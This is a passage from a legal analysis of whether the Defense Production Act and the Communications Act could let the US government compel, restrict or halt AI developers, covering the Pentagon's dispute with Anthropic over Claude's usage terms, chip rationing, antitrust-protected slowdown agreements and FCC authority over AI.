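The reach of priority orders depends largely on whether the Act can make a company supply something outside its normal business. According to Baker, whose work Rozenshtein draws on, agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. The statute gives this view some support, because it applies to any person the president finds "capable" of performing the contract, and a company can be capable of making something it has never sold.

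Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, replies that the text doesn't go that far. If Congress had meant to impose such a duty, Baker writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The wording also supports Baker's reading. The government can compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", but its order can't take priority over others if there are none, as with a product that the company does not make.

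The agencies' own documents are also in tension with the broad reading. The regulation lets a company refuse an order for "an item not supplied". In its guide for contractors, FEMA tells a business to accept a rated order if it normally sells the material or service and can meet the delivery terms. A company in court would certainly quote both documents, though neither settles what the statute means.

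The best precedent for the broad reading is the production of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 18, 2020, President Trump found that ventilators and protective equipment met the Act's test for scarce and critical materials, and delegated the priority and allocation powers over health resources to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The administration then invoked the Act to have General Motors, a car manufacturer, make ventilators. This shows that an administration was willing to use the priorities power outside a company's usual line of business, but not that a court would have enforced the order against an unwilling company, because General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a specialist manufacturer and did not fight the order.

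Other uses during the pandemic were more conventional. Baker reports that the Trump administration used the Act sparingly at first, and later prioritized contracts 18 times to channel raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments. The Biden administration prioritized supply contracts so that Merck could help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Baker calls this a "friendly" use, worked out in consultation with industry. These cases are weak support for a contested order, since the companies mostly wanted to do what the government asked.

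Baker's argument about the priorities power is more persuasive. The allocation power has fewer limits in its text, and an administration that wanted to impose unusual terms on an AI developer would probably rely on it.

### Existing Claude on new contract terms

In the mildest version of its demand, the Pentagon would want the same Claude under the same usage policy, with a new contract that reserved computing capacity for the Pentagon or guaranteed that its requests were processed first. The priorities power clearly covers this. Anthropic already sells the service, so Baker's objection does not apply, and Rozenshtein describes the authority as well established.

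The Pentagon's complaint was about what it could do with Claude, and faster access would not have changed that. The Act would have been a good remedy if Anthropic had been short of computing power and had served commercial customers before the Pentagon.

### Claude without usage restrictions

Rozenshtein thinks the most likely version of the demand is that Anthropic leave the model unchanged but drop the contract terms that prohibited certain uses. The legal dispute would begin with whether the model without those terms is still the same product.

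The government would say that Anthropic already supplies unrestricted Claude, since the weights and abilities are the same and only the contract terms differ. Anthropic would say that its restrictions are part of the service and that it offers unrestricted Claude to nobody. If Anthropic were right, the government would be ordering a product the company does not supply, and would have to defend the broad reading of the Act that Baker disputes.

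Even if the government won that point, the priorities power would be an awkward basis for the order. The regulation lets a company refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms. Commerce could direct otherwise, but Anthropic could still argue that the statute grants a power to set priorities among orders, and that a customer who wants to use a product for a purpose the company's terms forbid is not asking for priority. The ban on discriminating against rated orders would help the Pentagon only if Anthropic had given a comparable customer more freedom. Otherwise, the Pentagon would be asking for better terms than comparable customers had.

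The allocation power gives the government a stronger argument, because it expressly allows conditions. An order might allocate some of Anthropic's service to the Defense Department on the condition that the department could use it for any lawful purpose. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation provision's language arguably tilts the case toward the government. He reports that Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the 2024 survey of existing authorities, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

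The history of the allocation power favors Anthropic. In the early 1950s officials relied on it to divide scarce metals such as copper and aluminum between weapons makers and civilian factories, and Baker found that the government has barely used it since the Korean War. "Allocate" ordinarily means dividing up a supply, and the Pentagon was not short of Claude. A judge who read the word that way would see the conditions as rules for dividing scarce goods, and would hesitate to let the government use them to rewrite a contract when nothing was scarce. The text is broad enough that the government could win, but this would be a new use of the power, and after *Loper Bright* the judge would not have to defer to the government's reading.

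Winning might also have gained the Pentagon less than it expected. A model's training influences which requests it refuses, and deleting a contract clause does not change that training. If Claude still refused a task that the new contract allowed, the Pentagon would need Anthropic to alter the model.

### A retrained Claude

An order to retrain Claude would require Anthropic's staff to do new technical work and produce a model the company did not want to make. Retraining looks much more like creating a new product than changing contract terms does. Baker's objection therefore applies in full, as does the regulation's ground for refusing an order for "a service not performed".

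The government could still argue from the text that retraining a model is a form of "development" of a critical technology item, which the Act's definition of services includes. It could add that Anthropic already adapts models for national-security customers, as it did with the Claude Gov models it announced in 2025, so custom training is a service it performs. That argument would have some force if the Pentagon wanted a similar adaptation, but less if it wanted Anthropic to remove safeguards that the company had kept in every version it sold.

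Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones in 2015 and 2016. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that helps courts carry out powers they already have. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of these requests, finding that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". Under the DPA, the Pentagon would have a stronger case than the FBI did, because Congress wrote the DPA to compel companies to perform work. But the judge's concern would remain, since a general power to direct suppliers does not obviously include a power to make a company re-engineer its product against its own policies.

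Retraining would also raise a free-speech question if a company's choices about how to train its model count as editorial choices. The major-questions doctrine would give a court another reason to demand clearer words from Congress. The government would be more likely to lose on this version than on the other two.

### The Sable Offshore order

Within a week of the Anthropic deadline, the Justice Department adopted a broad reading of Title I in a dispute about oil. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, set out this reading in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law*, an opinion published on March 3, 2026. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts.

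Sable Offshore, a Houston company, operates a large oil field in federal waters off California. In December 2025, Sable told the Energy Department that state agencies were blocking its pipeline, and asked for an order requiring it to operate both the field and the pipeline. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted the company's account of the facts without verifying it. Bloomberg reported that by March the war with Iran had also caused a shortage of crude oil (*Trump to Invoke Emergency Law for Offshore Oil Company Sable*, 2026). On March 13 the Energy Department ordered Sable to resume pumping immediately. The order overrode state regulators who had kept the pipeline offline after an oil spill in 2015 (Dodge and Tucker, *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*, 2026). California sued ten days later (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*,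 2026).

The opinion matters for AI mainly because it interprets "allocate" to let the president compel production, not just distribute what already exists. The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that the president can allocate services, and that services include any effort needed for production, so the president can allocate a company's capacity to produce. It cites two rulings by federal trial courts, in Texas and Tennessee, in suits against Tyson Foods over its meat plants during the pandemic. The Texas court held that the allocation power allowed the president to require meat plants to stay open.

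The Pentagon could use the same reasoning to claim a share of Anthropic's engineering capacity. But Sable was ordered to produce oil from an oil field, and Tyson's plants were to keep processing meat. Neither company had to make something outside its business, so these precedents do not answer Baker's objection. Section 101(c) gives the president a separate power to order priorities and allocations that "maximize domestic energy supplies". The opinion relies on that power as an additional basis for the Sable order, and Congress has written no equivalent for AI.

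The opinion also argues that a court probably could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to review the finding that an order is necessary for national defense. The Defense Production Act leaves that finding to what the president "shall deem" necessary or appropriate, and the Supreme Court held that similar wording in a law on CIA dismissals left no standard for review. If courts agreed, Anthropic could not have disputed the Pentagon's need for unrestricted Claude, but it could still have argued that the Defense Production Act did not authorize that kind of order, because a finding of necessity does not expand the powers that Congress granted.

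The boldest part of the opinion concerns state law. Under ordinary constitutional doctrine, a valid federal order overrides a state law that makes compliance impossible. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and says that the president could name particular state laws in an order and tell Sable to disregard them. It reads section 707 as expressly overriding state law and as protecting Sable from penalties under an existing court settlement about the pipeline. The wording supports this reading only in part, because section 707 bars "damages or penalties" and a court order to stop pumping is neither. To override such a court order, the government has to rely on the validity of the DPA order itself, which California disputes.

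Unlike Anthropic, Sable wanted the order. An AI developer might likewise ask for one to build a data center without state permits or to escape a state safety rule that conflicted with a defense contract. The National Law Review's *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act* (2026) also points to potential uses well beyond the California dispute. Section 707 would protect the developer if a court later struck the order down, and the state would have to bring the challenge.

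### The reported talks about Nvidia

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on November 12, 2026, and the board reinstated him on November 23. The Washington Post then reported that Hegseth and the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the DPA to press the board to reinstate Huang. According to the Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*, one of the Post's sources said that the Act could "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects". That would have disrupted the company's commercial plans and reduced its profit. An unnamed Pentagon official replied that the conversations "never happened" and that none of the department's leaders had made such a proposal.

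The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* does not establish that anyone threatened Nvidia. It cites a person familiar with the board's thinking, who said the board did not regard the talks as a threat.

The Act gives the government no power to choose a company's chief executive, and section 101(a) excludes contracts of employment from the priorities power. The officials reportedly discussed using the Act indirectly, by having the government place burdensome military orders unless the board cooperated. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Post that the law did not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts. Such orders would have to serve an approved defense program and state definite quantities and delivery dates, and the government would have to pay for the chips.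 But if the Pentagon needed them, Nvidia would find it hard to prove that the order was a punishment, and harder still if courts accepted the Justice Department's view that they cannot review that need.

A threat may work even when its legal basis is doubtful. Baker observes that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result without using the law. Anthropic held out, but a smaller developer that depended on government contracts might comply rather than risk losing in court.

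### Why the Act no longer allows seizure

The government cannot use the DPA to take a model, or the company that makes it, if the company refuses to sell. Congress let the requisition power in Title II, which Truman had bypassed, lapse in 1953, near the end of the Korean War. That year it also cut back most of the government's Title I control over the civilian market. It formally repealed Title II in 2009, according to the U.S. Code's *Short title*. A supply order under the surviving titles is a forced sale in which the government pays for what it gets and the company keeps its property and management.

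The other seizure power from the steel case, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still law. It covers articles and materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. To use it against an AI developer, the government would have to persuade a court that a model is such an article and that the developer's offices or data centers count as a plant.

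## Restricting chips and coordinating companies: allocations, voluntary agreements and the Act's expiry date

Priority-rated orders make companies produce and sell. A stopping order, which halts training or caps its size, requires a power to restrict, and the closest one in the DPA is the allocation power in section 101. A president who prefers cooperation could use section 708, which gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they coordinate under government supervision. Section 708 is permanent, but the allocation power expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

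### The two findings in section 101(b)

Section 101(b) limits the otherwise broad allocation power. Under the U.S. Code text, the president may not control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without finding that:

1. the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense; and
2. the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs for the material without disrupting normal civilian distribution so badly that it causes appreciable hardship.

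To illustrate the second finding, suppose manufacturers ship 1 million AI chips a quarter and defense programs need 50,000 of them. Priority-rated orders would leave 950,000 for civilian buyers, and a president would struggle to show hardship. If defense programs needed 600,000, civilian buyers would compete for the other 400,000 and some would get none. The president could then make the finding and ration the remaining chips, perhaps putting hospitals ahead of advertising companies.

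Presidents have made these findings during shortages. President Trump's order of March 2020 noted that the pandemic threatened to strain the healthcare system, then made the findings for medical supplies in a single sentence. It let the Secretary of Health and Human Services add other medical resources to those covered and control their civilian distribution. In a 2022 determination, President Biden gave the Secretary similar control over the ingredients of infant formula. The findings can evidently be brief when the facts obviously support them. But both presidents were trying to get scarce goods to people who needed them.

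Agencies have added further limits. The Energy Department's rule, which FindLaw reproduces, permits allocation only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply for defense or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. It also forbids rationing at the retail level and taking a disproportionate share of any one company's civilian market. Commerce, which would handle chips, has separate allocation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. These cover orders requiring a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to stop using certain materials, so Commerce already treats some restrictions as a form of allocation.

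### Rationing chips to stop training

Suppose the president cites the allocation power to bar any developer from using more than 20,000 AI chips in one training run. Chips are a material under the Act, and the first finding would be plausible whenever buyers were waiting for them.

The second finding is the main obstacle, because it concerns the government's need for the chips. A president who wants to stop training for safety reasons does not need the chips, and only wants to keep developers from using them in a certain way. In the example above, somebody uses every chip whether defense programs need 50,000 or 600,000, but under the stopping order some would sit idle or do other work. The government could reply that national defense requires preventing dangerous models, but that is a reason to regulate developers, and section 101(b) concerns shortages. Commerce's rules don't solve this problem,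 because a cap on training does not free anything the Pentagon has asked for, as a ban on using copper in civilian goods frees copper for weapons.

The Office of Legal Counsel's argument that courts cannot review a president's judgment of necessity is also weaker under section 101(b). The argument relied on the words "shall deem" in section 101(a). Section 101(b) uses "finds" instead and lists what the president has to find, so a judge could check those findings.

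Rationing new chips would do little about the chips that developers already have. To restrict those, the government would have to allocate data-center capacity. The text is more favorable to the government here, because section 101(b) mentions only materials, and computing time in a data center is more naturally a service or a facility. Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991 but did not add them to section 101(b). Read literally, the Act would let a president ration computing time on the condition that nobody used it for a training run above the cap, without making either of the findings that section 101(b) requires.

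A court would probably resist that reading. According to the Code's notes, Congress generally ended these powers over the civilian market in 1953, except where defense demand and shortages threatened serious dislocation. It would be strange if Congress had reversed that policy for the whole service economy by inserting one word 38 years later. "Allocate" also normally means dividing up a supply, which was Anthropic's best argument against the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted Claude. Still, section 101(b) does have this gap, and a government lawyer drafting a stopping order would do better to apply it to data centers than to chips.

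The DPA could slow training with less legal risk if the slowdown were a side effect of defense orders. If the Pentagon really needed a large share of the country's computing for defense programs, it could take that share through rated orders, leaving commercial developers less for training. The government would have to pay for the computing, and the slowdown would last only as long as the defense need did.

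### How a voluntary agreement works

Section 708 lets competitors make a "voluntary agreement" to help provide for the national defense. The U.S. Code sets out a long procedure:

1. The president finds that current conditions may directly threaten the national defense or preparations for it. The president can delegate the rest to a Senate-confirmed official, who must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to approach them.
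2. The official issues rules for developing and carrying out agreements, again with the Attorney General's approval.
3. The official or a delegate chairs the meetings that draft the agreement. Representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC take part. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a verbatim transcript. The public may attend unless the subject qualifies for a closed session.
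4. The official approves the agreement, certifies in writing that it is necessary, and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds in writing that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that it could not reasonably be achieved without an agreement.
6. The agreement runs for five years and can be renewed. A federal employee attends every meeting held to carry it out, and the official or the Attorney General can end it at any time.

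If an event degrades or destroys critical infrastructure and the president personally determines that a specific agreement is necessary, the official may skip the advance consultation in the first step. A major AI-assisted attack on the power grid could count as such an event, but a warning that an attack was likely would not.

A company facing an antitrust claim can raise the agreement as a defense. It must prove that it followed section 708, the rules and the agreement's terms, that its conduct fell within the agreement's scope, and that the government actively supervised the agreement. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), the original Act let the president grant blanket immunity, which Congress replaced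 with this narrower defense in 1975.

The procedure is slow even when the companies and the government want the same thing. In June 2026 President Trump authorized the Defense Secretary to use section 708 with munitions makers, whose production had proved too low during the Iran war. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said work on the agreement had begun around September 2025 (CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*).

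### A slowdown agreement among AI laboratories

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement among competitors. As the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

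The defense in section 708 does not apply to that lawsuit. It covers only steps taken to develop an agreement that the president initiated, or to carry out one that the government approved. Statements executives made on their own initiative fall outside it, as would private talks between laboratories before an official sponsored them. The companies could not rely on the liability shield in section 707 either, because section 708 provides that nothing else in the Act creates antitrust immunity.

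For future talks, section 708 could provide much of what Amodei requested without new legislation. The president should be able to make the initial finding, since it requires only conditions that "may" pose a direct threat. The Attorney General's finding would depend on what the laboratories wanted to agree on. Sharing information about dangerous capabilities, or adopting a common test for help with biological weapons, would restrict competition very little. A joint cap on training is much harder to justify. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts automatically condemn naked price-fixing and market division, and a promise among rivals to hold back better products partly resembles both. To approve a cap, the Attorney General would have to explain in writing why shared testing or a joint security standard was not enough.

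Subscribers could also argue that section 708 exists to increase supply. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-152* (1975) provided for agreements on preparedness programs and on expanding production beyond essential civilian demand. Congress has since replaced that wording with "the national defense", which is broad enough to cover a slowdown that addresses a security threat. But the section's heading still refers to expanding capacity and supply, as do FEMA's rules (eCFR's *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981)). The current text should prevail over a heading and an old rule, but an administration would be wise to write new rules for AI, as the Energy Department has done for its own agreements.

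Even if the Attorney General approved the agreement, the defense would cover only claims under antitrust laws and similar state laws. The Congressional Research Service doubts that it extends to state consumer-protection claims, which chatbot subscribers could easily add. The agreement would also bind only the companies that joined it, and section 708 gives the government no power to make anyone join. If one leading laboratory stayed out, it would benefit from the others' slowdown. Section 708 can therefore make a slowdown legally safer for companies that already want one, but the government cannot use it to order companies to stop.

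### Lapses and extensions

The DPA has a sunset clause, which ends most of its powers on a set date unless Congress renews them. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It has let the powers lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Recent renewals have been short:

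| Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Funding law that ended the 2025 lapse | January 30, 2026 |
| Annual defense act, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law, September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

Section 2004 of the stopgap bill, as printed in the Congressional Record, moved the Act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and the president signed the bill on September 2 (White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026)). The Act was therefore still in force when President Trump used it for fuel production in October. He relied on section 303, which provides financial support (Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026)). He did not use the Act's rationing power.

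Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), published on October 29, expected Congress to pass either a broad year-end package or another short extension, and did not rule out a partial government shutdown. If Congress misses the date, the effects would be roughly those of the 2025 lapse. Haynes Boone's alert *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that agencies could not issue new rated contracts during that lapse, but companies still had to perform existing ones. A supply order that the Pentagon had already placed with an AI developer would therefore still be binding, but a cap on chips or computing probably would not, because the clause that preserves existing obligations covers contracts and similar commitments. The government could still prosecute a company for violations committed before the expiry.

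Four sections never expire:

- Section 104 bars wage and price controls that Congress has not approved.
- Section 707 protects companies that comply with orders.
- Section 708 covers voluntary agreements.
- Section 721 governs the review of foreign investments.

A separate 1975 law also preserves section 101(c)'s power over energy supplies, on which the Sable order partly relied. Section 705 is not on the permanent list, but it keeps its own power to gather information available for two years after the Act ends. After a lapse, the government could still question AI developers and sponsor talks among them, but it could not begin rationing their computing.

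### The proposed renewal to 2031

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on March 4, 2026 (FastDemocracy's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026)), and filed its report in April. Its sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson, later offered the text as an amendment to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). In July the House passed the defense bill, which included a renewal of the DPA through 2031, by 216 votes to 212 (Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*), but the Senate would still have to agree.

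The bill would tie some uses of Title I to a national emergency or natural disaster that the president has declared, or to a public health emergency. In the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), this condition is part of section 101(b), so it would apply when the president controls civilian distribution of a material. The Pentagon could still place ordinary rated orders without an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's overview, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), describes the condition more broadly, as a requirement for invoking Title I at all.

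Under the new text, a president would need a declared emergency as well as the two existing findings to ration chips. The rationing could last one year, plus up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that the extension was essential, so this power could not support an order to stop training "until further notice." The new limits, like the existing ones, mention only materials, so the bill would leave the gap for data-center capacity open. However, it would delete the words "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president could issue a priority or allocation order only after judging it necessary to the national defense. That change would affect every supply order and stopping order, including those about data centers.

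Grabow would want the Act cut back further, arguing that a law for wartime mobilization has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". The October fuel action is a good example. CBS News reported that the administration planned to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, though the country already produced more of both than it used and experts expected little effect on prices.

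Defenders of a broad Act see it as central to keeping the defense industry supplied, and agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. They can also cite the pandemic, when some members of Congress complained that President Trump was using the Act too slowly. A definition of national defense limited to the threats of 1950 would have excluded both medical supplies and cyberattacks on power grids. H.R. 7688 would widen the definition to include public health emergencies while putting tighter conditions on Title I. For AI, the conditions matter more than the definition, because dangerous models already fit within national defense fairly easily. A stopping order is weak mainly because the president's power under the Act to distribute scarce resources is different from a power to forbid their use.

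## The Communications Act of 1934: emergency powers and the Federal Communications Commission

A stopping order requires a power to shut something down, which the DPA does not clearly give. Section 606 of the Communications Act gives the president a drastic but limited power to close or take over certain communications equipment in an emergency. The same Act created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose everyday powers apply mainly to companies that carry communications, including telephone, radio, television and cable companies. In December 2025, President Trump asked the FCC to consider a reporting standard for AI models.

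### What section 606 allows

Two subsections in the U.S. Code text might apply to AI. To use either, the president must consider doing so necessary in the interest of national security or defense.

| | Subsection (c) | Subsection (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A proclaimed war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve US neutrality | A proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States |
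| What the president may close | Radio stations, and devices that can emit radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and are suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles | Any facility or station for wire communication |
| What the government may use or control | "Any such station or device" | Any such facility or station |
| Which FCC rules the president may suspend or amend | Those for stations and devices that can emit electromagnetic radiation | Those for wire facilities and stations |
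| Time limit | None stated | Six months after the war or threat ends |

Presidents declare national emergencies often, so the trigger in subsection (c) is easy to meet. Subsection (d) is harder to use, although a conflict such as the 2026 war with Iran could qualify if the president formally proclaimed a state or threat of war. Subsection (d) also lets Congress end the powers early by a concurrent resolution, which the president does not sign. That safeguard has probably been unenforceable since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot change legal rights without sending the measure to the president.

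The government must pay just compensation when it uses or controls equipment. If the president offered $400 million for the use of a facility and the owner thought this too little, the owner would receive 75%, or $300 million, and could sue for more. The section provides no compensation for closing equipment, so the owner of a facility that the president shut down would have to seek it under the Constitution. A company that willfully disobeys risks a $5,000 fine, but a person may go to prison for a year, or for 20 years if the aim was to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

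### How presidents have used it

The power over wires has a precedent from the First World War, when Congress let President Wilson take over the country's telephone and telegraph systems in July 1918. He took over all of them, but their existing managers kept running them. That authority ended with the war. The 1934 Act originally gave the president a similar power over radio only. A Justice Department opinion on the original wording of subsection (c) concluded that the president could take over radio stations, or control a station without taking it over, to block messages harmful to national security and foreign policy.

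On December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt issued an order in the Federal Register on the use and control of radio stations. Eight days later, *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), a report by the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, recommended a matching power over wires. The committee explained that the armed forces might need a line too urgently to negotiate with several thousand independent telephone companies, but that no agency planned to take over communications in general. Congress enacted the power over wires as subsection (d) in January 1942. President Truman revoked the wartime orders in 1947.

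Congress rewrote subsection (c) in 1951 to cover equipment that an enemy might use for navigation. Planners feared that Soviet bombers would home in on American broadcasts. Under the CONELRAD plan, most stations would have gone off the air during an attack, while the rest shared two frequencies. Since 2012, a standing order has let the director of the White House science office use most of the section 606 powers, but only after the president has made the necessary proclamation and findings.

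Bullock and colleagues write that no president has ever used section 606(c). Roosevelt's 1941 order seems to contradict this, at least for the section's original wording. Their claim that using it against AI would be unprecedented is better supported.

### Whether a data center is a station, a device or a wire facility

The argument for using subsection (c) against AI starts from the word "device". Every computer leaks some radio energy, and a chip running at 2 gigahertz does so within the listed range. Bullock and colleagues think the definition could arguably include most of the computers, servers and data centers used to create and run AI. If so, the president could close them in an emergency or require a licence for their continued operation.

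The words about navigation are the main difficulty. FCC rules limit the stray emissions of commercial computers above 960 megahertz to 300 microvolts per meter, measured 10 meters away. Field strength falls roughly in proportion to distance, so at five miles (8,047 meters) the signal would be:

300 × 10 ÷ 8,047 ≈ 0.37 microvolts per meter

Aviation standards call for about 70 microvolts per meter from a radio beacon, so a server that complied with the FCC's limit would emit too weak a signal to serve as one. The five-mile threshold makes sense for the range of a signal but not for software, which can guide a ship on the other side of the world. That weakens the argument, which a government lawyer might make, that a server is a navigational aid if it runs an AI system that plans routes. The history of the 1951 amendment also suggests that the term refers to beacons.

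The clause on government use offers a better argument. It covers "any such station or device", and "such" could refer back to the start of the subsection, which mentions all devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiation, with no requirement that they be useful for navigation. That reading would let the government take control of a data center, with compensation, in any national emergency. But it would also let the government take control of every mobile phone and microwave oven in the country, so a court would probably prefer the narrower reading.

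The president can also amend FCC rules, which already cover computers, but subsection (g) bars any amendment that the FCC itself would have no legal authority to make. The FCC can limit a server's radio interference but has no evident authority to limit what the server computes, so a president could not write a cap on AI training into the equipment rules.

Subsection (d) has no navigation test and fits modern networks better. The Act defines wire communication as transmission by wire, cable or a similar connection, including the facilities and apparatus "incidental to such transmission". That covers the fiber lines into a data center and the routers that direct traffic. The owner need not be a telephone company, because the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce specifically had in mind the thousands of miles of wire owned by companies in other businesses. A cloud company's private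 line between two data centers is a close modern equivalent.

A data center's chips are harder to bring under the Act than its network connection. They use the network but mainly do calculations, so it would be odd to call them incidental to the connection. Ball and Frazier, who found no clear authority in the Defense Production Act for compulsory vetting of models, also reject the Communications Act as a basis for it. That seems right for section 606 in peacetime, though the power over wires would matter in a war.

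### Cutting the connection and stopping the training

Subsection (d) fairly clearly supports the president's authority to close a data center's outside lines after proclaiming a threat of war. Customers could then no longer use any model that ran there. If the developer had no other site, its product would be off the market within minutes.

Cutting the lines would not necessarily stop a training run. The trillion-parameter model used earlier to illustrate the reporting thresholds needs 20 trillion tokens of training data. At about four bytes per token, that is 80 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can deliver in under two hours. The developer could load the data first, then train for weeks with on-site staff and no outside connection. Cutting the lines would halt training only if the developer had split the work between several data centers.

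The government would have to close the cables between the chips to stop training at a single site, because the chips exchange results constantly during a run. Those cables transmit signals by wire, but the Act applies to interstate and foreign communication, and traffic between two racks in the same building is neither. The government could respond that the whole site belongs to an interstate network. It would still be using a power over communications to control computing, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide independently whether the statute allows that.

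Section 606 is therefore of limited use for the sample orders. It could not support a reporting order, because it gives no power to demand information from developers. It could support a testing order only indirectly, if the president closed a developer's public connections until the developer submitted its model. The developer could object that the closure served as a licensing scheme and that the country's defense did not require it. A stopping order could halt a developer's service but usually not its training. A supply order could give the government the use of communications equipment, and perhaps of a data center on the generous reading of "such device", but the section does not mention software or staff labor.

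The Act better supports the secrecy order. In wartime, the government could control a laboratory's outside lines to keep it from uploading a model's weights, much as the early Justice Department opinion envisaged for radio messages. However, at two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. The government would need some other power to stop someone from carrying the weights out and publishing them elsewhere.

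### Where an AI model falls in the Act

The FCC can act without an emergency, but it must work within the categories Congress wrote into the Act in 1996. Telecommunications means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A company that sells this to the public is a common carrier, like a traditional telephone company, and the FCC can regulate its prices and practices closely. An information service offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information via telecommunications". The FCC cannot treat the provider of an information service as a common carrier.

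A chatbot used over the internet is an information service on almost any reading, because the user sends a question and receives text the model generated, so the content changes completely. Training a model is even further from telecommunications, because the developer is not yet offering a service to anyone. A model that a customer downloads and runs on a laptop may be neither an information service nor a telecommunications service, since it works without a connection.

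The FCC can still regulate particular uses of AI where another part of the Act applies. In February 2024 it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the restrictions on automated calls. That ruling applies to callers and does not give the FCC authority to supervise the developers of voice models.

The FCC has some "ancillary" authority over wire and radio communications beyond its express powers. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington required the agency to tie any use of that authority to a specific responsibility Congress had given it, so a general interest in safe AI would not be enough.

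### The net neutrality ruling

The dispute over net neutrality shows how strictly courts now apply these categories. Net neutrality rules forbid internet providers from blocking, slowing or favoring lawful traffic. The FCC reinstated them in 2024, classifying broadband as a telecommunications service to gain the power to do so. On January 2, 2025, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck the rules down in *In re MCP No. 185*.

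The FCC had argued that websites and apps provide the information, while the broadband company only carries it. The judges replied that the statutory test is whether a company offers a "capability" for retrieving information, which broadband plainly does. A provider can offer that capability without creating the web pages its customers retrieve. The definition also requires the service to work "via telecommunications", as broadband does, so including transmission does not make the service as a whole a telecommunications service.

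The FCC had changed its classification of broadband several times since 2002, and courts had deferred to the agency and upheld conflicting classifications. The Sixth Circuit relied on *Loper Bright* to stop deferring and adopted what it considered the best reading of the statute. It decided the case without needing the major-questions doctrine, which another panel had invoked when it suspended the rules in August 2024.

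This makes it very hard for the FCC to regulate AI developers as common carriers. A broadband company carries its customers' data to places they choose. If even that is an information service, a company whose model writes essays and software is much more clearly one. The ruling did not concern AI, and courts elsewhere need not adopt its reasoning. It also did not decide whether the FCC could impose a lighter duty on an information service, such as disclosure. That became the more important question at the end of 2025.

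### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and objects to a patchwork of 50 state regimes. The order gives federal officials several tasks:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, including any that make models "alter their truthful outputs", and deny some federal broadband money to the states that have them.
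- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws of that kind.
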